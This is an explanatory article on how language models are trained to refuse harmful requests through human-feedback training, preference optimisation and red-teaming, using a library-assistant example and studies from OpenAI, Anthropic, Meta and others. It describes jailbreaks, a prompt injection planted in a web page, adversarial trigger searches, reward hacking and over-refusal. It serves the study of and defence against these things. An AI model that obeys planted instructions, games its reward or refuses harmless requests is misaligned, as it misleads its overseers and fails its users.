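# Human-feedback training and red-teaming as ways to make language models refuse harmful requests: cost, speed and generalisation

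## What human-feedback training and red-teaming each do

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests and refuse some. The refusals come largely from training, and developers use two main tools to produce them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people judge to be better. Red-teaming is a search, by people or other models, for inputs that make a model break its rules. Both take labour, computing power and time, and with either it is hard to know how the model will respond to a harmful request in a form its developers never tried.

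### From text predictor to assistant

Development begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. When given a question, it may continue with more questions, because that is what comes next on many web pages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

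Suppose a public library uses human-feedback training to build an assistant that discusses novels but never gives away an ending. The staff first write down what it should refuse, what it should answer and how; these are its *content rules*. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair, a reader has asked who the murderer is, and one answer names the gardener while the other offers to go over the clues in the early chapters. The labeller marks the answer about the clues as better, and the record of that choice is a *preference label*. The staff use many such labels to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer, including answers about novels that no labeller ever saw. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

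Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied this method to GPT-3, a pretrained model, after first training it to imitate answers that the labellers had written. For the reinforcement-learning stage they used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model now scored the answers in place of the labellers. Much of the method's savings comes from this substitution, as does much of its risk, because the assistant learns whatever the reward model scores highly, including mistakes.

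Human-feedback training does not inherently favour refusal. OpenAI used it to train the InstructGPT models, and labellers preferred the largest of these to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. Yet in most cases the InstructGPT models also followed instructions that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, they wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size. Ouyang and colleagues had decided to allow this. They noted that the same technique could train a model to refuse, but left that to later work.

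Whether RLHF produces refusals therefore depends on which prompts are used in training and what the labellers reward. It can also cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a forbidden one. For example, if the library's labellers reward caution wherever the word "ending" appears, the assistant may decline to say how the Hundred Years' War ended.

### Finding a failure and removing it

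Now suppose a librarian spends an afternoon trying to get the assistant to reveal a novel's ending. She might wrap her request in a piece of fiction or write it in another language; each such family of disguises is an *attack style*. A prompt that gets her the ending is a *jailbreak*, and a reusable wording that works for most of the novels in the catalogue is a *universal jailbreak*. By evening she has a list of failures, but her attempts have not changed the assistant.

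The term "red-teaming" sometimes includes the training that follows an attack and sometimes does not. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) uses it only for the structured exploration of a new system's risks, and the findings may or may not go into training afterwards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists uses that involve no training, such as discovering new risks, looking for gaps in existing safeguards and building better measurements. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing costs, because finding an attack and training a model to withstand it are separate tasks with separate costs.

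The librarian's list has several possible uses. OpenAI's account of its own campaigns has staff check whether each example breaks an existing policy or exposes the need for a new one, and then turn the good examples into automatic tests for later models. The library could also build a *filter*, a separate classifier that screens what goes into the model, what comes out or the activity inside it; here it might hold back any answer that names a culprit. Or the staff could put the attacks, together with proper answers, into the next round of training. That is *adversarial training*. (Where an attacking model and a defending model train against each other at the same time, the name is *self-play*.)

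Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used one set of attacks in two of these ways. Their red-team workers saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one, and the team used those choices to train a reward model that gives harmful replies low scores. They then trained some models by RLHF, using the reward model. In a separate setup, they left the model's weights unchanged, generated 16 replies each time, and passed on only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. The attacks supplied information for both methods, but whether to use it to change the model was a separate decision. The models whose replies were filtered were the hardest of all to attack, though they tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

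RLHF changes a model, while red-teaming finds material that often goes into the same reinforcement-learning step, so asking which of the two to use is slightly misleading. One can sensibly compare two sources of training signal, ordinary prompts whose answers people have judged and attacks that somebody went looking for.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected data from both sources in a single project at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one task, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The core dataset held 44,000 comparisons from the requests for help and 42,000 from the attacks.

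Labels for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Labels from ordinary requests therefore mislead a reward model about refusal, presumably because they teach it that complying is better. Reward models trained on both kinds of label learned to favour help in general and a polite refusal when the request was harmful. Assistants trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team than those trained for both. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper, Anthropic deliberately left out the red-team labels to make purely helpful assistants, then taught them harmlessness by other means.

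This is good evidence that a model needs harmful requests somewhere in its training, but weaker evidence that ingenious attacks are valuable. Bai and colleagues used the red-team task to collect harmful requests of every sort, and their own example, a request for help planning a bank robbery, can be asked plainly. A cleaner test would train one model on plainly worded harmful requests and another on the same number of attacks that had succeeded against an earlier version, then compare the two.

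The timing of the attacks matters too. Bai and colleagues gathered the core dataset from a model that had had no RLHF and had learned its behaviour from sample dialogues. They later added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming. In the last phase, they used RLHF models that they updated roughly every week, and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from red-teaming. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons therefore record how people broke a model with few trained refusals. Attacks on a model that already refuses well provide different information. They are also harder to obtain, since Ganguli and colleagues found that RLHF models became more difficult to red-team as they grew larger.

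### Counting successful attacks

Suppose the librarian makes ten attempts on each of 20 novels, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed. Her *attack success rate* is 6%. If those 12 successes are spread over nine different novels, she got the endings of 45% of the novels within ten attempts, and researchers also call that figure an attack success rate. A published rate means little unless the reader knows which of the two it is and how many attempts were allowed.

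A person, program or model, called the *grader*, must also decide what counts as a success, for example whether "the gardener had reason to be nervous" gives away the ending. A more lenient grader will lower the success rate even if the assistant hasn't changed.

An attack can also be *static*, meaning it is fixed beforehand, like a list of trick questions. An *adaptive* attack changes in response to the model, as when the librarian rewords her request after each refusal. The choice between them can change a study's conclusion. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that sample dialogues with a well-behaved assistant were an effective way to make a model safer. But when Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models given such dialogues in live conversation, the models were not significantly harder to break than plain language models.

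Even an adaptive test may use only disguises that training has already covered. To find out whether refusals generalise, the library can train its assistant on the fictional framings alone and test it on requests in other languages, which are then a *held-out attack style*.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden thing. *Prompt injection* uses text, often hidden in a web page, a file or the result of a software tool, to get a model to follow instructions it should not obey. Suppose a reader asks the library's assistant to summarise a page of book reviews, and the page contains an instruction for any AI system to recommend a particular bookshop. If the assistant recommends the bookshop, its mistake is following an instruction from the page, since the reader did nothing wrong and praising a bookshop breaks no rule about endings.

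Training a model to resist jailbreaks won't necessarily help it resist prompt injections, or vice versa, because the two require different skills. To refuse a jailbreak, the model has to recognise what the user is really asking for, however the request is disguised. To resist an injection, it has to track where a piece of text came from and how much authority that source has, even if the instruction looks innocent. The problems can overlap, since hidden text may ask for something harmful.

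The largest recent results in red-teaming, including those from OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, concern prompt injection. A steep fall in successful injections is evidence that searching for attacks and retraining on them can work. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model will refuse a harmful request from its own user.

### Origins and present practice

RLHF began in games and simulated robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks whose goal people can recognise but would struggle to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Non-experts compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices and trained the agent on its scores. People had to judge under 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it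 new behaviours like the backflip. Fresh comparisons during training also kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Researchers then applied the method to summarising text, and four papers in 2022 brought it to assistants and their refusals. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instructions of all kinds, and Bai and colleagues added red-team attacks as a second source of labels. Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model as the attacker and, according to Ganguli and colleagues' summary, found offensive remarks about particular groups and leaks of private training data. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks written by people for others to study and train on.

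By 2026, trained refusals were one layer of protection among several. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers against cyber misuse as refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection and disruption of abuse. The reasoning, given in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that when one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a similar arrangement for biological risks in an earlier OpenAI product, with account suspensions and rapid patching behind the refusals. Red-teaming helps with more than one layer. OpenAI used automated attacks to improve GPT-5.6's protection against universal jailbreaks, and it tests new safeguards against known jailbreaks. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals than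 with GPT-5.6 Sol and safer responses to difficult requests, some from production traffic and some from human red-teamers. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. OpenAI gives no separate figure with these results for attack styles left out of training, so the gain could come from refusals that generalise better or from training that covered more of the test.

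## Training refusals from human preference labels

Companies often don't publish details of this stage of training. Meta described it unusually fully when it released Llama 2-Chat, an assistant whose weights anyone could download. The model is long out of date, but later methods mostly change one step or another of the procedure in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

### Rules, prompts and labels

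Developers have to write the content rules before labellers can apply them. Meta's rules covered crime, hateful and otherwise harmful conduct, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. They also defined a good answer as one that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks of what the user wants, and then adds further information if possible. Meta revised the rules as new risks turned up.

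The labellers wrote the prompts themselves. For the safety data, they tried to draw out unsafe answers, using a list of broad kinds of disguise that included role play, misspelling and languages other than English. Their job therefore included some red-teaming from the start. At first they also wrote example answers for the assistant to imitate. Meta stopped this after a few thousand safety examples, because the assistant's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average labeller's, and put the effort into comparing answers instead.

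For each comparison, Meta sampled two answers from different variants of the model and varied the randomness to give the labeller a real choice. One prompt in the Llama 2 paper asks for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. An early version of Llama 2-Chat wrote the email, while the final version declined and suggested honest ways of writing to people. A labeller comparing these two answers would prefer the email if told to judge helpfulness, because it does what the user asked, but would prefer the refusal if told to judge safety.

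The labeller also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, and Meta collected a safety label for each answer. The chosen answer was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of the safety comparisons. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, where the labeller could only choose the less bad answer. Meta left out any pair in which a labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons, most of them presumably about helpfulness, and added roughly 1.5 million from public datasets.

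### From labels to a score

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced. Instead of predicting the next token, the new layer outputs one number for the whole answer. To fit that number to the labels, Meta and most other developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

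P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
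| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |

If the labeller chose the refusal and the reward model scores it 1.0 above the scam email, the loss is 0.31. If the model instead scores the scam email 1.0 above the refusal, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the weights is nearly three times as strong.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score would not change the result, so the scale has no natural zero. A reward model trained this way can rank two answers, but its scores don't show whether either is acceptable.

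Meta also subtracted a margin, based on the strength of each preference, from the gap between the two scores before computing the loss. With a margin of 1.0, a pair whose scores differ by 1.0 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta's safety reward model agreed with the labellers on 64.5% of held-out safety comparisons. Agreement was 94.3% on pairs that a labeller had marked "significantly better" and 55.3% on those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Most comparisons between a plain refusal and a full set of harmful instructions probably belong to the "significantly better" group.

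### From a score to a refusal

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model as it was when this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the new model gives, and it is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number β sets how much drift costs. Without the penalty, the assistant can wander off to strange answers that resemble nothing the labellers saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. Touvron and colleagues found that it made training more stable and reduced *reward hacking*, in which answers get high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people.

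Suppose the model could give only two answers to the scam request, and that at the start it refuses 5% of the time and writes the email 95% of the time. The refusal scores 1.0 higher. For this objective, the best possible result has a simple form:

new odds of refusing = old odds × e^(score gap / β).

The refusal rate rises to only about 12% with β at 1, to 89% at 0.2, and to above 99.9% at 0.1. All three cases use the same labels and reward model, so a developer's choice of β can determine whether the assistant usually writes scam emails or almost never does.

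A real model can give a vast number of answers and builds each one token by token, so nobody can compute the best result directly. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, scores them, makes the better ones more likely and limits the size of each change. Meta ran it for 200 to 400 rounds with β between 0.005 and 0.01, on rescaled scores. Meta used a simpler method, *rejection sampling*, for its earlier versions. This method takes several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to imitate it.

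As the assistant changes, it produces kinds of answer that the reward model was not trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week, using the latest version of the assistant. A team that collects labels once and then trains for months saves on wages, but its reward model is not updated for the new kinds of answer.

Touvron and colleagues tested the effect of safety data by holding about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raising the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. Safety scores rose steeply, and average helpfulness scores stayed level. However, the scores came from their own reward models, so the experiment mainly shows that the assistant learned to give responses that those models score highly.

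### Where labels and scores mislead

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the weaknesses of RLHF as a whole and separates problems that better engineering might solve from limits inherent in the method. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites the survey for three of these weaknesses: data quality, reward hacking, and complications in optimising the model, each of which can damage refusals.

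Even careful labellers can produce bad data. When asked only which answer to the scam request is better, one sensible person may prefer the one that follows the instruction and another the refusal. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University measured such disagreement in *Safe RLHF*. Labellers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers also spot-checked the labels, approving at least 90% of the separate ones but under 80% of the combined ones.

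Such disagreement affects the scores. If 62% of labellers prefer the refusal, the Bradley–Terry fit settles at a score gap of about 0.49, which predicts that preference rate. In the two-answer example with β at 0.2, training would then raise refusals from 5% to only about 38%, compared with 89% for a gap of 1.0. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reward model already captures how divided the labellers are.

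Reward hacking is harder to notice, since the number that the developer watches keeps improving. The way to catch it is to use a grader that played no part in the training. Meta kept a second, more general reward model for this purpose and saw no divergence, which Touvron and colleagues thought might be thanks to their frequent updates. They also compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT twice, once with their own reward models as the judge and once with GPT-4. The lead was smaller under GPT-4, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Some difference of that sort is to be expected when a model has trained against one of its judges. (GPT-4 may have had biases of its own, of course.)

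A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a correct label. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), current methods often learn correlations instead of the actual causes of people's feedback. If the refusal wins on a prompt containing the word "bomb", the label fits both a rule against helping with explosives and a rule against the word itself. Llama 2-Chat sometimes refused harmless requests that contained such words, and did so more often as Meta added safety data. Pairs that distinguish the two rules would help. For example, the helpful answer should win when the prompt asks about bomb disposal in a war film.

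The same fault can let a harmful request through. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two requests to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other outright, which was a little more open about its purpose. The second request sounded more suspicious, but the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

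### Separating safety from helpfulness

A single overall preference mixes judgements of helpfulness and safety. One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. On safety pairs with a clear winner, the safety model matched labellers' choices 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The gap was much larger on helpfulness pairs with a clear winner, where the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%. Meta had included some safety data in the helpfulness model's training and some helpfulness data in the safety model's. This probably explains why each model did so much better on the other's type of pair than the reward models of Bai and colleagues, which scored well below chance.

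Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so the two scores then have to be combined. Meta used only the safety score if someone had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used only the helpfulness score. So for the scam request, writing the email well does not raise the assistant's score. The cut-off alone would have been a weak guard. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones, so the rule depended heavily on the tags.

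Dai and colleagues replaced the switch with a limit on harm. Their labellers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and the safety marks trained a *cost model*, which gives harmful answers higher scores. The marks add a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, so a positive cost indicates an unsafe answer and a negative cost a safe one. When the researchers instead used the raw output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, so the rankings evidently carried information that the marks did not.

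With a zero in place, the goal becomes to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average cost at or below zero. The standard tool for problems of this form is a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, which works as a price on harm. The assistant trains to maximise

helpfulness − λ × cost,

and λ goes up while the average cost is over the limit and down once it is safely under. Suppose the scam email has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 2, and the refusal a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −2. When λ is 0.5, the email wins by 2 to 1. When λ has climbed to 1, the refusal wins by 2 to 1. They change places at 0.75, and nobody has to know that number in advance.

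To test whether adjusting λ, the weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness, during training improved results, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, produced more balanced models, but with smaller gains than the adjustable λ.

After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because from the second round on researchers also attacked the model by hand and added the successful prompts to the training pool. They put a tenth of each batch of attacks into the test set, so the test prompts were new, but some used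 kinds of attack that were also in the training data.

Ji and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the comparison between separate and combined labels with a larger dataset of 166,800 preferences. They trained three small models with each type of label and compared each trained version with the original model.

| Starting model | Harmlessness win rate, combined labels | Harmlessness win rate, separate labels |
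|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Helpfulness win rates were also three to six points higher with separate labels. But the models with combined labels were trained with ordinary RLHF and those with separate labels with the constrained version, so the win rates don't isolate the effect of the labels. The labellers' higher agreement is better evidence for asking separate questions.

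A limit on the average cost can let harmful answers through. If nine answers have a cost of −1 each and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the model passes. That may be good enough for ordinary users, but an attacker is searching for the harmful answer. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee more. Later variants have tried to tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that requires high statistical confidence that the limit holds, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a moving one.

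### Dropping the reward model or the labellers

The formula for the best refusal rate can also be used to find the score gap. Suppose training raised a model's refusal rate on the scam request from 5% to 89%, with β at 0.2. The refusal must then have scored about 1.0 higher than the email. Since we can calculate this gap from β and the probabilities before and after training, a separate reward model is, strictly speaking, unnecessary.

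*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is built on this observation. It puts the implied gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the assistant on the labelled pairs themselves:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]).

The two models start out identical, so the implied gap is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. As the refusal becomes more likely and the email less likely, the loss falls, to 0.31 when the refusal rate reaches 89%. A developer can run this like ordinary supervised training, without a reward model or newly sampled answers.

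However, basic DPO learns only from answers sampled earlier, so if training produces a new bad habit, the preference pairs may not include it. PPO scores new answers that the assistant writes throughout training, including its new mistakes. A team using DPO can sample and label again between runs, as Meta did each week, but this loses much of the saving. DPO can also include a safety constraint. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed one version, and SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem of Safe RLHF by supervised learning.

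Other developers kept reinforcement learning but replaced some of the human labellers. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model use a written principle to decide which of two answers was less harmful. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's rule-based rewards split the content rules into clauses and use these to give detailed feedback. For the library assistant in the earlier example, one clause might be that the answer doesn't name the culprit, and another that it doesn't lecture the reader for asking.

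Rules written this way are easy to change. If the library decides that the assistant may reveal the endings of books over a century old, it can edit a clause and grade every stored answer again overnight, whereas human labellers would need new instructions and weeks of work. Automated grading also produces different errors. Human labellers make mistakes in different directions, which partly cancel out, but a single automated grader that misreads sarcasm, or a language it handles poorly, will misread it in every pair, and the assistant will learn the mistake thoroughly. Ji and colleagues report that combining human and AI labelling made the labels much more consistent, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

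### Safe completions

None of these methods settles what a good refusal looks like. In many datasets it has been a flat "no", and the assistant has had to decide from the request alone whether to give it. Yuan and colleagues, at OpenAI, argue that this made o3 inconsistent over the pyrotechnics. They instead trained GPT-5 to produce *safe completions*, which give as much help as the content rules allow and are judged for safety by what they contain.

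Their method builds on an earlier one in which the model reasons over the written rules before it answers. In the imitation stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, one model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

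r = h × s.

The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a useful alternative. For the scam request, a finished email might have h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of zero. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal that offers to explain how people recognise such scams might get 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero always gets a reward of zero, whereas under Safe RLHF's subtraction a large enough helpfulness score could offset the safety penalty.

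However, the formula can reward a mild violation if the answer is useful enough. A grey-area answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 scores 0.7, which is higher than the safe alternative.

OpenAI tested the idea by training two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, using a setup like its o4-mini model's. The team ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Safe completions made answers safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left safety about the same on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The one small decline in safety was on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity, as one would expect from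 a formula that tolerates mild violations.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the automated graders. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

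GPT-5 also did better than o3, and its failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in more than their refusal training, so the matched pair better shows what safe completions add. The prompts in the main tests came from everyday users, some of them malicious, and not from a determined search for weaknesses. The results are good evidence that judging the answer works better than judging the tone of the request, but they do not show how well the method withstands a new jailbreak.

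More recent work has tried to make replies more useful while still refusing firmly. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Preference training compared with imitation

Preference training takes a lot of work, and a model can learn to refuse simply by imitating examples. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*), Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) examined whether adding preference training makes a model more resistant to attack. They studied *adversarial triggers*, strings of text found by automated search that make a model comply with a harmful request when a user adds them to it.

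The main experiment covered 13 open models. Six of them, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had received safety training with RLHF or DPO. Meade and colleagues ran three searches for triggers on each target, which was either a single model or a group of models, and tested the results on all 13. They used 25 harmful requests, scored the answers with an automated grader, and measured how much each trigger raised the attack success rate compared with using no trigger.

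Triggers found on the imitation-trained Vicuna and Guanaco models had almost no effect on the six preference-trained models, but worked on several of the others, though not reliably. Two other automated attack methods, one of which produces fluent text, gave similar results. Even a search aimed directly at the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat raised the success rate by only four percentage points on average.

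Meade and colleagues also tested models that had learned safety by imitation alone. One was the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained to copy Llama 2-Chat's answers. It refused ordinary harmful requests nearly as well as the preference-trained models, and on average better than one of the Starling models, but it was far weaker under attack. After 100 steps of the search, triggers had raised the success rate by at least 40 points on the imitation-trained models but had not raised it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat or the Starling model. A model can therefore learn to refuse from another model's answers without gaining its resistance to attack, and a test with plainly worded requests won't reveal the difference.

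The one properly controlled comparison in the paper doesn't support the idea that preference training causes the resistance. Meade and colleagues took one model with 1.3 billion parameters and one dataset, the comparisons released by Bai and colleagues, and trained one copy by imitation and another by DPO. The DPO copy broke just as quickly as the imitation copy and about as badly. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work, and they may be right. The more resistant models could also owe their resistance to something else that Meta, Google and others did, such as extensive red-teaming by people or training on much more safety data. Triggers found on other models also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was preference-trained too, and this is further evidence against a simple rule that preference training makes models resistant.

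Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and on some preference-trained models many searches had found nothing by then. They showed that triggers for these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were hard to find with the methods of the time, but they do not claim that no working trigger exists. Testing whether the preference labels were responsible would require repeating the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison on a model the size of Llama 2-Chat, with the same prompts and the same amount of red-teaming on both sides.

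## Red-teaming with people

Some of Llama 2-Chat's resistance to automated triggers may have come from the people who attacked it during development. In a red-teaming campaign, organisers recruit many attackers, give them a shared task and record what they find. The organisers' choices at the start largely determine which weaknesses the campaign can uncover.

### Planning a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans red-teaming campaigns that use outside testers. The organisers first choose which harms to probe, then ask who might cause each one, who would suffer and how. The answers give the testers a hypothesis to check. Priorities depend on the product: for GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated on the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5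 System Card* (2026) lists targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology.

The choice of testers depends partly on the harms being tested. A crowdworker can tell whether an answer is insulting but probably not whether a laboratory protocol would work, so the organisers need biologists to test for biological harms. An open competition attracts many people with different ideas, though the organisers have less control over what they try. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' professions, ages, locations and languages. A company's own staff can start earlier and help brief outside testers, but outside testers have less of a conflict of interest when they judge the results.

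The organisers must then decide which version of the system to open up. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Version under test | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model is capable of | It behaves unlike the final product |
| Model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Where those safeguards fail | The rest of the product's protection is missing |
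| Complete system before release | Whether attacks get past the safeguards together | It may lack the monitoring and account bans of the live product |
| Live product | What a real attacker could do | Users already have access |

Testers learn the most about refusals at the second level. In a complete system, a filter may block a harmful answer that the model has already written, and the tester sees only that the attack failed.

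Some testers get access that an ordinary attacker would not have. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute's experts unreleased prototypes, model versions without some of the guardrails, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that the experts could attack the others separately. This access helps testers find flaws quickly, so the time they take is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

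Open-ended instructions for testers suit a search for unknown risks, while a fixed list of harms makes results easier to compare. Testers limited to one message per conversation can't try attacks that build up over several messages. OpenAI asks its testers to record the full exchange, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating, so staff can later turn the finding into a test.

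### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested in 2022 are now outdated, but the team published its instructions, methods and doubts in unusual detail. It hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made the 38,961 attacks in the released dataset. Each worker wrote down a plan and then chatted with a model, usually for one to four turns, without knowing which model it was. The worker saw two replies at each turn, which gave them twice as many chances to find a harmful one.

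The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types: plain, given sample dialogues, filtered by a reward model, and trained by RLHF. Nearly half of the attacks went to the largest model with sample dialogues, because the team needed them to train the reward model. Each of the other 11 models received between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the reward model scored every reply, with each conversation taking the score of its worst reply. By the reward model's scores, RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, and the largest of them matched the filtered models. The other three types showed no such trend. By the attackers' ratings, no type of model became clearly harder to break with size.

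This weakens the study's best-known finding. The RLHF models were trained with the same reward model, so some improvement in its scores was expected. Still, the attackers' ratings may have been too noisy to reveal a real trend. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. Because people disagree this much about what counts as harm, a campaign needs a clear definition of success before it begins.

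### A public competition

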